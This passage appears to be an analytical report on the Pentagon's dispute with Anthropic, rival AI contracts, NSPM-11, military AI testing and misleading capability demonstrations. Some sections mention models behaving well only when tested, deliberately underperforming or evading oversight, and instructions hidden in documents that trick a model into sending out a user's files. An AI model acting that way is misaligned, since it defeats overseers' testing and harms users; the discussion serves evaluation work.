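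Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, and had not meant it for an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She was also troubled that, under the majority's reading, a contractor that disagrees with the Defense Secretary about terms would have to give in or risk a formal finding that it threatens national security. At the hearing, she had called the designation a "spectacular overreach", Law & Crime reported in *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

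Her point about consequences is hard to answer. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading all of them manipulate their products. The law still requires the Secretary to find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But if courts defer heavily to him on both questions, his choice largely determines which companies count as risks.

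The two rulings are compatible as readings of two different statutes. The appeals judges wrote that they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, since "adversary" suggests ill will and "any person" does not. The findings about motive are harder to reconcile. Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide order and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, which went far beyond keeping Claude out of defence systems. The refused clause may explain the narrow exclusion and anger may explain the rest, though Hegseth signed both determinations on the same day.

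For now, the department may keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. Other agencies may use it, and contractors may use it in their other business.

Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by the panel or by the full appeals court. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

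The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small sample, but the importance of the question also makes a rehearing plausible.

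Congress could settle the matter before the courts do. In July, next year's defence bill included language that would stop the department from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a spectator's account of the California hearing.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. The company reports three limits: the department may not use its systems for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons or to make high-stakes automated decisions. Two of these sound almost exactly like the limits that led to the break with Anthropic.

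The contract wording that OpenAI published is more permissive than the company's summary of it. It allows the department to use the system for all lawful purposes. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, and the limit on high-stakes decisions depends on the same rules. Anthropic had wanted a prohibition that applied regardless of what those rules allowed.

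If the clause follows policy as it changes, the department can expand what it is allowed to do by rewriting a directive. OpenAI says the agreement fixes the rules as they stood when it signed, which would prevent this, but only if the department's lawyers read it the same way.

The surveillance wording also has a gap. After criticism of the first text, OpenAI and the department added a ban on *intentionally* using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, but Amodei was partly worried about unintended collection. An analyst who uses a model to investigate a foreign target and ends up with detailed profiles of several thousand Americans may have broken Anthropic's rule but not OpenAI's.

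OpenAI may be in a stronger position to enforce its terms than Anthropic was. It says it will supply its models only through the cloud, run its own safety filters and keep staff with security clearances involved. If that works as described, OpenAI has some chance of noticing a breach. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the business to it. Outsiders can't inspect the filters to see who is right.

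The department's own lawyers are the first to decide whether an operation is lawful. OpenAI can object, and it says it could end the contract over a breach. But it has to know about the operation to do either, and the staff who know may not be allowed to tell the company's lawyers. No published contract term gives the decision to a neutral third party.

Press accounts of Google's 2026 agreement for classified work describe weaker limits still. The agreement reportedly says that the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and that Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. "Not intended for" reads more like a statement of expectations than a prohibition. The government also has the right to request changes to Google's filters, which gives it a say over limits in the model.

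These terms help explain why the department could accept limits from OpenAI that looked like the ones it had rejected from Anthropic. Both newer agreements allow lawful use as a baseline and let the government judge what is lawful. The department had fought Anthropic over who would make that judgment.

### A system that no supplier may change

NSPM-11 made the department's position policy for all national security agencies. Under section 2(c), a company needs federal approval to disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the agencies rely on.

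The rule changes little for a model on an isolated network. Anthropic could already only supply a new Claude Gov model, which the department and the cloud companies then tested before anyone used it. The rule matters more for systems that a developer hosts and updates itself, because a change can reach users overnight.

Requiring official approval for material modifications can delay security fixes. Suppose a developer discovers that a sentence hidden in a document can trick its model into sending a user's files to a stranger. The developer can fix the problem for commercial customers that afternoon. But if the fix counts as a material modification, military users keep the vulnerable version until an official approves the new one. By then, the people most likely to exploit the flaw may have learned of it from the commercial patch.

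Skipping approval isn't safe either. A developer's patch that makes the model more cautious with strange documents may also make it refuse captured enemy papers, which are often strange. An intelligence officer might fairly call that a degraded system. Somebody has to retest the model on the agency's own work, and that takes time.

Agencies could reduce the conflict by agreeing in advance which changes count as material, and by setting up a fast route for urgent fixes, with the old version kept ready in case the new one fails. Filters are easier to handle than the model because an operator can add or remove one without retraining anything. These measures work poorly if the approving office has few people who understand the models.

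Section 3(b) contains the duty to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but it also provides for one-year waivers.

By granting waivers, the government admits that it sometimes can't carry out its threat without disrupting its own work. The department needed about seven months to stop using Claude, and a more deeply embedded supplier could take longer to remove. A waiver keeps the work going while the agency finds a replacement, but the supplier also learns how much the agency depends on it, which weakens the threat the next time.

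Ending a contract under section 3(b) is a milder step than a supply-chain designation because it does not by itself forbid other contractors to use the product. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a department unhappy with a model could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Section 3(b) offers roughly that remedy, three months after Hegseth chose the designation.

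### The NSA and Mythos

The NSA is part of the department that banned Anthropic, but it used one of the company's models after the ban. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before announcing Mythos in April 2026, a month after the designation, and offering it for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports that Lin cited in her ruling, the NSA and NASA began using the model at about that time. Meanwhile, the White House and Amodei discussed how the government and the company might work together on it.

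The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated this as evidence that officials did not fear sabotage. A government would not usually bring software into its code-breaking agency, the NSA, if it thought the supplier might sabotage it. Officials could have feared sabotage and still judged the risk acceptable at the NSA. The agency is better than almost any other customer at examining software, and a refused request does less damage when a model is helping to find weaknesses in computer code than when it is supporting a strike. But the government gave the court no evidence for this or any other explanation.

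The NSA later lost part of its access to a newer model, Mythos 5, in the same year that the Commerce Department restricted exports of Anthropic's models. Even an agency with the NSA's standing can lose access to a model it doesn't own. Neither of Anthropic's two limits on use concerned cybersecurity.

### The elected government and the supplier

Military policy belongs to people whom voters can remove. A president who uses force badly can lose an election, and Congress can cut off the money, but nobody can vote out the chief executive of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said after the April ruling that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company". Most people would agree with him if a radar manufacturer refused to let the military use its equipment to track a particular country's aircraft.

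The argument gets stronger as AI spreads through military systems. A limit that looks narrow in a contract may turn out to cover something urgent, such as defence against a swarm of drones that arrives too fast for a person to approve each shot. An emergency is a bad time to learn how the supplier interprets its own policy or to ask for an exception. The supplier may also add limits later, a possibility the government's lawyer raised at the May hearing. Only a few companies make the best models, and if they all adopted the same limits, they would in effect be making law for the armed forces without a vote, while rival powers would not have to follow it.

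The supplier also has a strong case, partly because it has seen its model fail in ways the customer hasn't. An engine maker can refuse to certify an engine for a certain altitude without taking command of the air force. If Anthropic was right that Claude could not reliably choose targets, selling it for that purpose would have endangered soldiers and civilians, even if the order to use it was lawful.

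"Any lawful use" also requires more trust than it seems to. The executive branch first interprets the law for itself, often in secret, and the old surveillance rules were based on the assumption that watching everyone would take an impossible number of people. When a new tool removes that obstacle before Congress has considered it, much may be lawful that no legislator chose to allow. A company that declines to help, as other businesses are free to do, does not stop the government from acting, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

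The two arguments conflict less than the people making them suggest. Lin, who ruled against the department, accepted that it may buy from whomever it likes, and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. If that is true, the government can set its own policy by buying elsewhere, and the supplier can refuse uses it objects to and lose the sale. The democratic argument is a good reason for the department to stop using Claude, but a much weaker reason to punish the company for refusing. Punishment may also discourage suppliers from telling officials what their models do badly.

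Disputes over use are hard to settle when a supplier refuses after the agency has come to depend on it. Anthropic's refusal worked somewhat like a veto, whatever the company intended, until the department had alternatives on its classified networks. The department is partly responsible for that, because it accepted the limits in 2025 and then let Anthropic become its only source.

Anthropic's objections to autonomous weapons and surveillance would also need different solutions. The weapons objection is mainly about reliability, so better models and convincing test results could remove it. The surveillance objection concerns gaps in the law, which only Congress can close.

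## Testing and monitoring AI systems in military and intelligence use

For decades, the Defense Department has tested whether equipment is reliable before troops depend on it. But it developed its methods for machines that change slowly, such as aircraft and missiles. Its 2024 manual on operational AI testing leaves out language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT.

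### Who tests a system and who can refuse it

A system goes through two main kinds of test before it enters service. In developmental testing, engineers check whether it meets its specification and look for faults while they are still cheap to fix. In operational testing, ordinary users try it under realistic conditions, and people independent of the programme judge the results. Software that finds 95 per cent of the tanks in stored photographs could still fail an operational test if its alerts reach the gun crew after the tanks have moved.

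The table shows the usual pattern for a large programme, based mainly on the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024).

| Stage | Who runs it | What evidence it yields | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental testing | The programme office and the contractor | Performance against the specification; known faults | The under secretary for research and engineering, who approves the test strategy for the largest programmes |
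| Operational testing | The armed service's own test agency, separate from the programme | How well ordinary users do their work with the system | The department's independent testing director, who approves test plans for programmes on an oversight list |
| Approval | The official in charge of the purchase decision | The test reports, weighed against cost and need | That official, and senior reviewers for some autonomous weapons |
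| Monitoring | The programme manager, with users and testers | Logs, complaints and changes in accuracy | A commander, who can stop using the system |
| Retesting | The same test organisations | A comparison with the earlier results | The official who approved the system |

The testing director can send back a poor test plan, but someone else decides whether to field the system and may do so even after a bad result. As under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael has to judge whether developmental testing is thorough enough, and he also oversees the office that is trying to get AI to troops quickly.

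Intelligence agencies outside the department have their own procedures. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for a common standard for AI assurance across the intelligence community (Pistillo and Stix, 2025, *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*).

### The independent testing office

Congress created the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed tests. The Senate vote was 91 to 5. Congress wanted a tester with no stake in any programme's success, so the director reports to both the Defense Secretary and Congress. In a letter published in August, members of the two armed services committees recount this history and ask Defense Secretary Hegseth to reverse his cuts to the office (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

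Hegseth had ordered those cuts on 27 May 2025, limiting the office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military staff. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding the best systems quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

Estimates of the cut vary because sources give different starting figures. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The letter cites the same GAO review but puts the original number at 126 and omits the later increase to 45.

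The office also cut the number of programmes it oversaw by about a third, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. By GAO's figures, it had roughly one civilian post for every three programmes before the order and one for almost every six just afterwards. By January it had about one for every four.

Those ratios understate the loss, because Hegseth also ended the office's contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the department's raw test data. For about two months, staff could not access that data. Some told GAO that they now had to oversee programmes in unfamiliar fields. By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, removing one of the public's main ways to learn that a weapon works badly.

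The armed services still run their own operational tests, but the cuts weakened the outside check on whether those tests are conducted honestly and thoroughly. GAO also heard concerns that the services might be using rapid prototyping to avoid operational testing altogether. The department's 2025 prototype agreements with AI developers don't show that anyone chose that type of agreement to avoid testing, but it would be a mistake to assume that the developers' models went through the full sequence of tests.

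### What the AI manual asks for

DOT&E's manual requires much more than an accuracy score. Most importantly, testers must keep a second set of test data in addition to the one they share with developers. This withheld set must contain nothing the model saw in training, and it should include unfamiliar conditions and faulty inputs. A model that has merely memorised its training examples will do badly on it.

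Testers must also attack the system, for instance by feeding it corrupted data, and study whether its users can predict what it will do and notice when it goes wrong. To make this possible, the programme manager has to give testers the training data and the model's technical specifications.

That is a reasonable demand to make of a contractor that trains a tank-recognition model to order, but it is much harder to enforce against a company that trains one model on a vast private collection of text and sells it to millions of customers. An agency that can't inspect the collection can't be sure the model wasn't trained on its test questions. Basing the questions on secret documents reduces this risk, since the developer is unlikely to have trained on them.

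The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples such as photographs marked "tank". It excludes generative AI, which includes every chatbot on GenAI.mil, until test procedures for it mature.

### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the Air Force ran three experiments, called DASH, to test whether AI could help staff plan battles. In the first, AI helped people find three times as many valid solutions, and machine errors were "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense.

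The second experiment, in August, tested AI tools on finding ways to strike a set of targets. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reported that the tools answered in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working without them. Major General Robert Claude (no connection with Anthropic's model) said the tools were about 400 times faster, but that not all their plans were workable. He told a conference covered by Breaking Defense (2025) that the developers had only two weeks to build them. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* mentions one case in which a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent.

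*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the Air Force's own account of the third experiment, held in September. Six company teams and one Air Force team brought tools to an unclassified site in Las Vegas, where they worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The tasks included planning long-range strikes, moving aircraft to a different base, and dealing with electronic, space and cyber problems.

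| | Military staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a plan | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Plans judged viable and tactically valid | 48% | 97% for the best tool |
| Plans judged unworkable | 52% | 3% for the best tool |

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the Air Force's experiment comparing AI tools with human planners in battle management, said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output. He also listed reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

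The organisers had chosen problems outside the participants' normal training and given them an hour to work under deliberate stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background documents, which the software retained but people forgot under pressure. The company with the 97 per cent score had also cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its tool could use. On a real operation, someone would have to do that work quickly with classified data. None of the tools was ready for use, and producing options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan.

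The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. The average tool may have done much worse, and the best human team much better. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the judges scored, which makes the 3 per cent failure rate hard to interpret. If the best tool produced 33 plans and one failed, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16 per cent. With ten failures in 330 plans, the plausible upper limit would be about 5.5 per cent.

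The speed figures also cover only the time to produce a plan. If an officer needs ten minutes to check the machine's plan, the saving falls from 18 minutes to eight.

DASH 3 is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can generate sound options quickly when people are tired, hurried and working outside their field. It is not an operational test, which would use the network, data and staff that the tool will have in service and follow the plan through to execution.

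### What language models change

Missile testers can list most of the conditions that matter, such as range, speed, weather and the target's movements. They test at the extremes and at some points between, and physics gives them grounds to assume that the missile behaves similarly in the gaps. Chatbot testers cannot make such a list because a soldier can type anything, and a small change of wording, or an instruction that an enemy has hidden in a captured document, may produce a very different answer. Even if a chatbot answered 3,000 test questions without a failure, testers could be confident only that its failure rate was below about one in a thousand on similar questions.

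Language models can also answer the same question differently each time. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a particular question 2 per cent of the time, a tester who asks once will probably miss it. The tester would need to ask about 150 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Software can easily repeat the question that often, but it is harder to find enough experts to judge the answers.

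Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warned in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) against defaulting to a machine's judgment. Users can easily do this when a system writes fluently, because its answers read as though a competent person had written them. Testers can measure this tendency by mixing answers they know are wrong with right ones and counting how many of the wrong ones users catch.

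A model may also behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Pistillo and Stix of Apollo Research, a company that evaluates models for deception, want agencies to test for this and related behaviour, such as deliberately underperforming or evading oversight. They concede that no evaluation can prove that a model will behave as intended, because evaluations can only find cases where it doesn't.

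The practical advice fits the existing testing sequence quite well. Before testing, agencies would write down the results they expect. They would start operational tests with unclassified, low-stakes work and refer any worrying behaviour back to developmental testing. They could also make a larger production order depend on the results.

### NSPM-11's definitions and deadlines

NSPM-11 requires that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The definitions are short and set no pass marks. The right-hand column suggests how an agency might test for each property in a tool that summarises intelligence reports.

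| Term | Definition in NSPM-11 | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Count the errors in summaries of ordinary reports |
| Robustness | Keeping up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Repeat with misspelt, badly translated or deliberately misleading reports |
| Steerability | The ability to shape the system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | Tell it to flag uncertain claims, and see whether it does so consistently |
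| Controllability | The ability to monitor the system's operation and results and correct it as needed | Introduce a fault, and time how long staff take to notice and switch to an older version |

These properties can conflict. A model that follows instructions readily is easy to steer, but it may also follow instructions an enemy has planted in a report. The definition of steerability also leaves open who sets the objectives, a question on which Anthropic and the department disagreed.

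Section 5(f) orders the Defense Secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the Director of National Intelligence to produce standard methods for testing AI in national security work. The methods should also cover how to maintain high-security systems after approval. The deadline was 3 October 2026, and it is unclear whether the agencies met it. The methods go first to two White House officials for review. The White House required publication only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never see the methods if they are classified.

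The rules on autonomous weapons are also due for revision. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, aims to reduce the chance that a failure causes a weapon to attack an unintended target. It requires testing and a way for people to intervene when a weapon starts to go wrong. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department would not discuss how it had applied the directive's review process to any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

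NSPM-11 gave Hegseth until 3 September to update the directive. As of early December, the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version.

In April the military approved new targeting doctrine that anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The department says that a human is always involved in critical decisions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that chooses targets should count as a weapon system, along with the drone that strikes them. That would matter for testing, because a planning tool could otherwise influence who gets attacked without going through the reviews required for weapons.

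The department is also reorganising its work on autonomous weapons under Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up on 30 September. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that one task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. Having the same people test and deploy a system would probably be faster, but it would weaken the separation Congress wanted in 1983.

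### Monitoring after approval

An AI system's performance can decline without anyone changing the system, which testers call drift. For example, a model that recognised an enemy's vehicles well may miss half of them after the enemy repaints them. DOT&E's manual tells programme managers to decide in advance what level of change will trigger new tests, and tells testers to help detect drift early. It also calls for ways to disengage a failing system or return to a previous version.

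Practice is less consistent. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets, and published the results in October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reported that officials from three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Officials from six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, so the survey can't show how common the gap is. Still, monitoring is hard to add late, because the system has to record the right information from the start.

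The department's responsible AI division, which could help, had filled only three of its ten posts by February. Its officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation.

### A model update, worked through

Suppose an intelligence agency has approved a tool that summarises field reports. A search engine finds the reports, a language model writes the summary, and analysts read it on a screen. The developer then supplies a new version of the model, and nothing else changes.

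| Earlier result | After the update |
|---|---|
| The network keeps secret data safe | Still holds, once staff have scanned the new files |
| The search engine finds the right reports | Still holds, unless the model also writes the search terms |
| Staff can read the logs and restore the old version | Needs a quick check |
| Summaries are accurate | Needs a full repeat |
| The model ignores instructions hidden in reports | Needs a full repeat |
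| Analysts catch the model's mistakes | Needs a repeat with real analysts |

Testers give the new model the same 400 reports they used for the old one, none of which the developer has seen. The old version got 28 summaries wrong. The new one corrects 20 of those but makes mistakes in eight that the old one got right, so it gets 16 wrong, and accuracy rises from 93 to 96 per cent. However, six of the eight new mistakes confuse two militias with similar names, so the tool has become worse for the analysts who follow that conflict.

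In the test, analysts caught 21 of the old version's 28 errors and missed seven. The new version writes more smoothly, and they caught only eight of its 16 errors and missed eight. One extra missed error could easily be chance, but the agency expected to halve the number of errors reaching its customers, and it has no evidence of any improvement.

The approving official could give most analysts the new version and leave the old one with the militia specialists, if the agency or its supplier can keep both running. If the testers send the failed reports to the developer for a fix, they need new reports for the next test, because the developer will have seen the old ones.

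All this takes time, and the department is trying to cut repeated reviews elsewhere. In September, Hegseth told the services not to repeat a safety review of a counter-drone system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That rule works when an engineer can predict the effects of a change by examining it. With a language model, the agency may have to run the tests to find out whether the change was material. A short automated test after every update, followed by a full one if the scores change, would be a sensible compromise, though it would catch the militia mistake only if it included reports on that conflict.

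## What a staged demonstration can prove

Officials often see an AI system at work before anyone has tested it properly. A company brings a laptop to a defence ministry, or an armed service invites a minister to a firing range, and the system does something impressive. This is a capability demonstration, in which the presenter chooses the task and the conditions.

A genuine demonstration proves that the system did something once under the conditions shown. If generals believe that software can't fly a fighter jet, one flight proves them wrong. But it doesn't show how often the software would succeed, or how well it would perform in bad weather against an unfamiliar enemy.

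A demonstration doesn't show the most a system can do. A system that fails in front of an audience may succeed a week later with better instructions or more computing time, so a failed demonstration is poor evidence that a danger is years away.

### How hidden attempts change the evidence

Suppose a system breaks into a protected computer on 5 per cent of its attempts, and the presenter tries it 50 times in private. The chance that every attempt fails is 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent, so the presenter has about a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. The presenter can then show the audience a genuine recording of one success without showing the failures.

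If a system succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| True success rate | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | More than 99.9% |
| 20% | 89% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

A recording of this kind is almost useless for telling a good system from a bad one. Suppose an official thinks a system is equally likely to work 90 per cent of the time or 5 per cent of the time. After 50 private attempts, the good system would almost certainly have produced a success to show, but the bad one would also have had a 92 per cent chance of producing one. The recording should therefore raise the official's confidence that the system is good only from 50 to 52 per cent. If the official instead picks a similar computer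 and watches one live attempt succeed, that confidence should rise to about 95 per cent.

Repeating the demonstration live helps, but less than most people expect. After ten successes in ten runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, because a system that fails that often would succeed ten times in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a failure rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence, the official would have to watch 59 successes in a row. The runs also need to vary, because ten break-ins to the same computer show little about whether the system could break into any other.

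Choosing which tasks to show has a similar effect to hiding attempts. A presenter might rehearse 40 different tasks, ten times each, with a system that succeeds 80 per cent of the time on each. There is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one task will have a perfect record. If the presenter shows a recording of those ten runs, the audience will think the system far more reliable on that task than it is. Ten new live runs would probably include a failure or two.

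A presenter who shows one success from many attempts isn't always cheating. Software can check whether a break-in worked, so a system can make 50 attempts by itself and keep any that succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the system has a 92 per cent chance of getting in. Nobody has an automatic check for a good battle plan. If an engineer read 50 plans and picked the best, the audience saw the engineer's judgment as well as the system's, and a staff officer who asks for one plan will usually get a worse one.

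### Selling a system and warning about one

Presenters may stage a demonstration to impress a buyer or to warn officials of a danger. A 5 per cent success rate can be too low to persuade the buyer but high enough to worry the officials.

A buyer needs the system to work nearly every time, so the failures matter most. Sellers have a reason to leave failures out of a demonstration and to choose easy conditions for it. A tool that finds the right target once in 20 tries is useless to a gun crew, even if the recording of its one success looks good.

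Someone warning of a danger may need to show only one success. If criminals can retry a cyberattack as often as they like, and failing has no consequences for them, a 5 per cent success rate is alarming, and a presenter who shows only a successful attempt hasn't misled anybody about the risk. The risk is lower if failures can expose the attacker. Suppose each failed attempt has a one-in-ten chance of alerting the defenders, who then shut the attacker out. The chance of getting in within 50 attempts falls from 92 per cent to about 34 per cent.

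Warnings are also subject to selection bias. The presenter can choose an old computer with known flaws, switch off the defences that a real target would have, or put an expert at the keyboard. The audience may never learn whether the same expert could have done the job without AI, and without that comparison it can't judge how much danger the system adds. A demonstration can also understate the danger, because the presenter may stop at the first frightening result or withhold the worst one for security reasons.

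People who stage a demonstration may have motives beyond the stated purpose. A developer that warns officials about its model is also telling them that the model is powerful, and a military unit that demonstrates a threat may hope for money to counter it. Officials can ask how the presenter arranged the demonstration even if they don't know the motive.

### What the presenter controls

| What the presenter controls | How it can mislead | What an official should ask |
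|---|---|---|
| Task | The presenter rehearses many tasks and shows the one that works best | Which other tasks did you try, and may we choose the next one? |
| Inputs | The data are unusually clean, or the system has met them before | Has the system seen this material or anything close to it, and can it use ours? |
| Hidden human help | An engineer corrects the system or picks its best answer out of sight | What did people do before, during and after the run, and may we see the full log? |
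| Number of attempts | The audience sees only the successes | How many times did you run this, including rehearsals, and what happened each time? |
| Time | Editing removes long waits, or the set-up took weeks | How long did it take from receiving the task to the finished result, including preparation? |
| Computing budget | One run uses more computing power than a user could afford | What did this run cost, and will our staff have the same budget? |
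| What counts as success | The presenter picks the measure after seeing the result | Who wrote down the pass mark, and when? |

Several of these questions depend on the presenter answering honestly. An official can rely less on that honesty by bringing three suitable tasks in a sealed envelope and asking the presenter to run each one once. A system that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would pass all three about once in 8,000 tries, while one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would do so nearly three times in four. Presenters may have fair reasons to refuse, such as the danger of running an attack on an unfamiliar network, but a refusal still leaves the official with weaker evidence.

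### The Sergeant York gun

The US Army learned how expensive a misleading impression of a weapon can be when it bought the Sergeant York, a pair of radar-directed 40-millimetre guns on a tank chassis. The Army wanted 614, at a cost of about $4 billion, to protect troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. To save time, it approved production in May 1982 after only limited tests.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Gun designed to protect ground troops* (1985) reported that the gun malfunctioned during several publicised demonstrations for congressional observers and the press. Connor (1984), testifying to a Senate committee for GAO, said that the Army had planned a durability test of 15,000 rounds and 4,000 miles, but the crews fired only about 3,600 rounds and drove less than 300 miles, partly because the weapon kept breaking down. The summary sent to Congress mentioned only that the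 Army had done less than it planned, so officials who relied on it could not tell how large the shortfall was or that breakdowns had contributed to it.

In June 1985 the Army fired the DIVAD gun at remote-controlled aircraft in New Mexico, in trials ordered by Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger. The manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, announced that the gun had destroyed six of seven jets and all three helicopters. John Krings, the first head of the Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E), pointed out that the targets could neither manoeuvre nor hover, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985).

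Congressman Denny Smith asked about the number of attempts after counting far more than 18 passes by the targets on an Army videotape. Nine kills in more than 18 passes is fewer than one for every two, which is much less impressive than nine out of ten. Two guns took part in each test, and sometimes two jets flew at once, so Smith reckoned the gun had even more chances than there were passes. He also criticised the presence of Ford staff, though Krings thought they had almost no opportunity to affect the data.

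The live firing proved that the gun could shoot down an aircraft. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes a separate operational test as the first attempt to assess the gun in a realistic battlefield environment. That test showed that helicopters could stop beyond the gun's range and fire at the troops it was supposed to protect. The live firing could not have exposed this weakness because its targets could not hover.

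Even then, officials disagreed about what the results meant. The test had 51 valid trials of 30 minutes each. Before the test, the Army had set a pass mark of 27 to 36 per cent fewer losses to air attack than with the older Vulcan gun.

- The Army's experimentation centre thought 51 trials too few and gave more weight to the 1,200 or so chances the gun had to engage an aircraft. It concluded that the gun was ineffective.
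- The Army's operational test agency removed trials in which it judged that the aircraft posed no threat. It concluded that the gun met the pass mark, though it acknowledged the limits of that measure.
- The Army's final assessment called the gun significantly better than the Vulcan and did not mention those limits.
- Krings's office found only a marginal improvement and judged the gun unsuitable for combat.

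The Defense Department told GAO that the Army's reviews formed a single process, and that the final assessment drew on additional and more valid results. That may explain some of the change, but an outsider should still worry about trials being removed after they were run. The centre's larger number also has a weakness, because the 1,200 chances occurred within 51 trials and so are not 1,200 independent tests.

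The reliability figures were harder to dispute. The Army required the gun to be available 90 per cent of the time, but in the test it was available at most 64 per cent of the time. Counting the time spent waiting for supplies and paperwork would have lowered that to about 33 per cent.

Weinberger accepted the independent office's view and cancelled the programme on 27 August 1985. By then the Army had received 64 guns and spent $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985). GAO found that fixed-price contracts had encouraged officials to keep buying on schedule, since delay would have lost them a good price. Such an incentive can keep a purchase going even when the seller has misled no one.

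### The missile that hit its target

On 10 June 1984 an Army interceptor carrying no nuclear explosive destroyed a mock nuclear warhead by running into it more than 100 nautical miles above the Pacific. This was the fourth flight of the Homing Overlay Experiment, and the first three had missed. President Ronald Reagan had recently proposed a shield against Soviet missiles, nicknamed "Star Wars", and his officials presented the hit as proof that such a shield was feasible.

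Nine years later, four unnamed former officials told the New York Times that the test was a fraud. One said that a radio beacon on the target had guided the interceptor to it. *Reagan's great lie in the sky* (Usborne, 1993) reports that Weinberger called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd", and that the civilian test director, William Inglis, said the beacons were there only for safety and tracking. Les Aspin, Defense Secretary by 1993, ordered an inquiry, and Senator David Pryor asked GAO to investigate.

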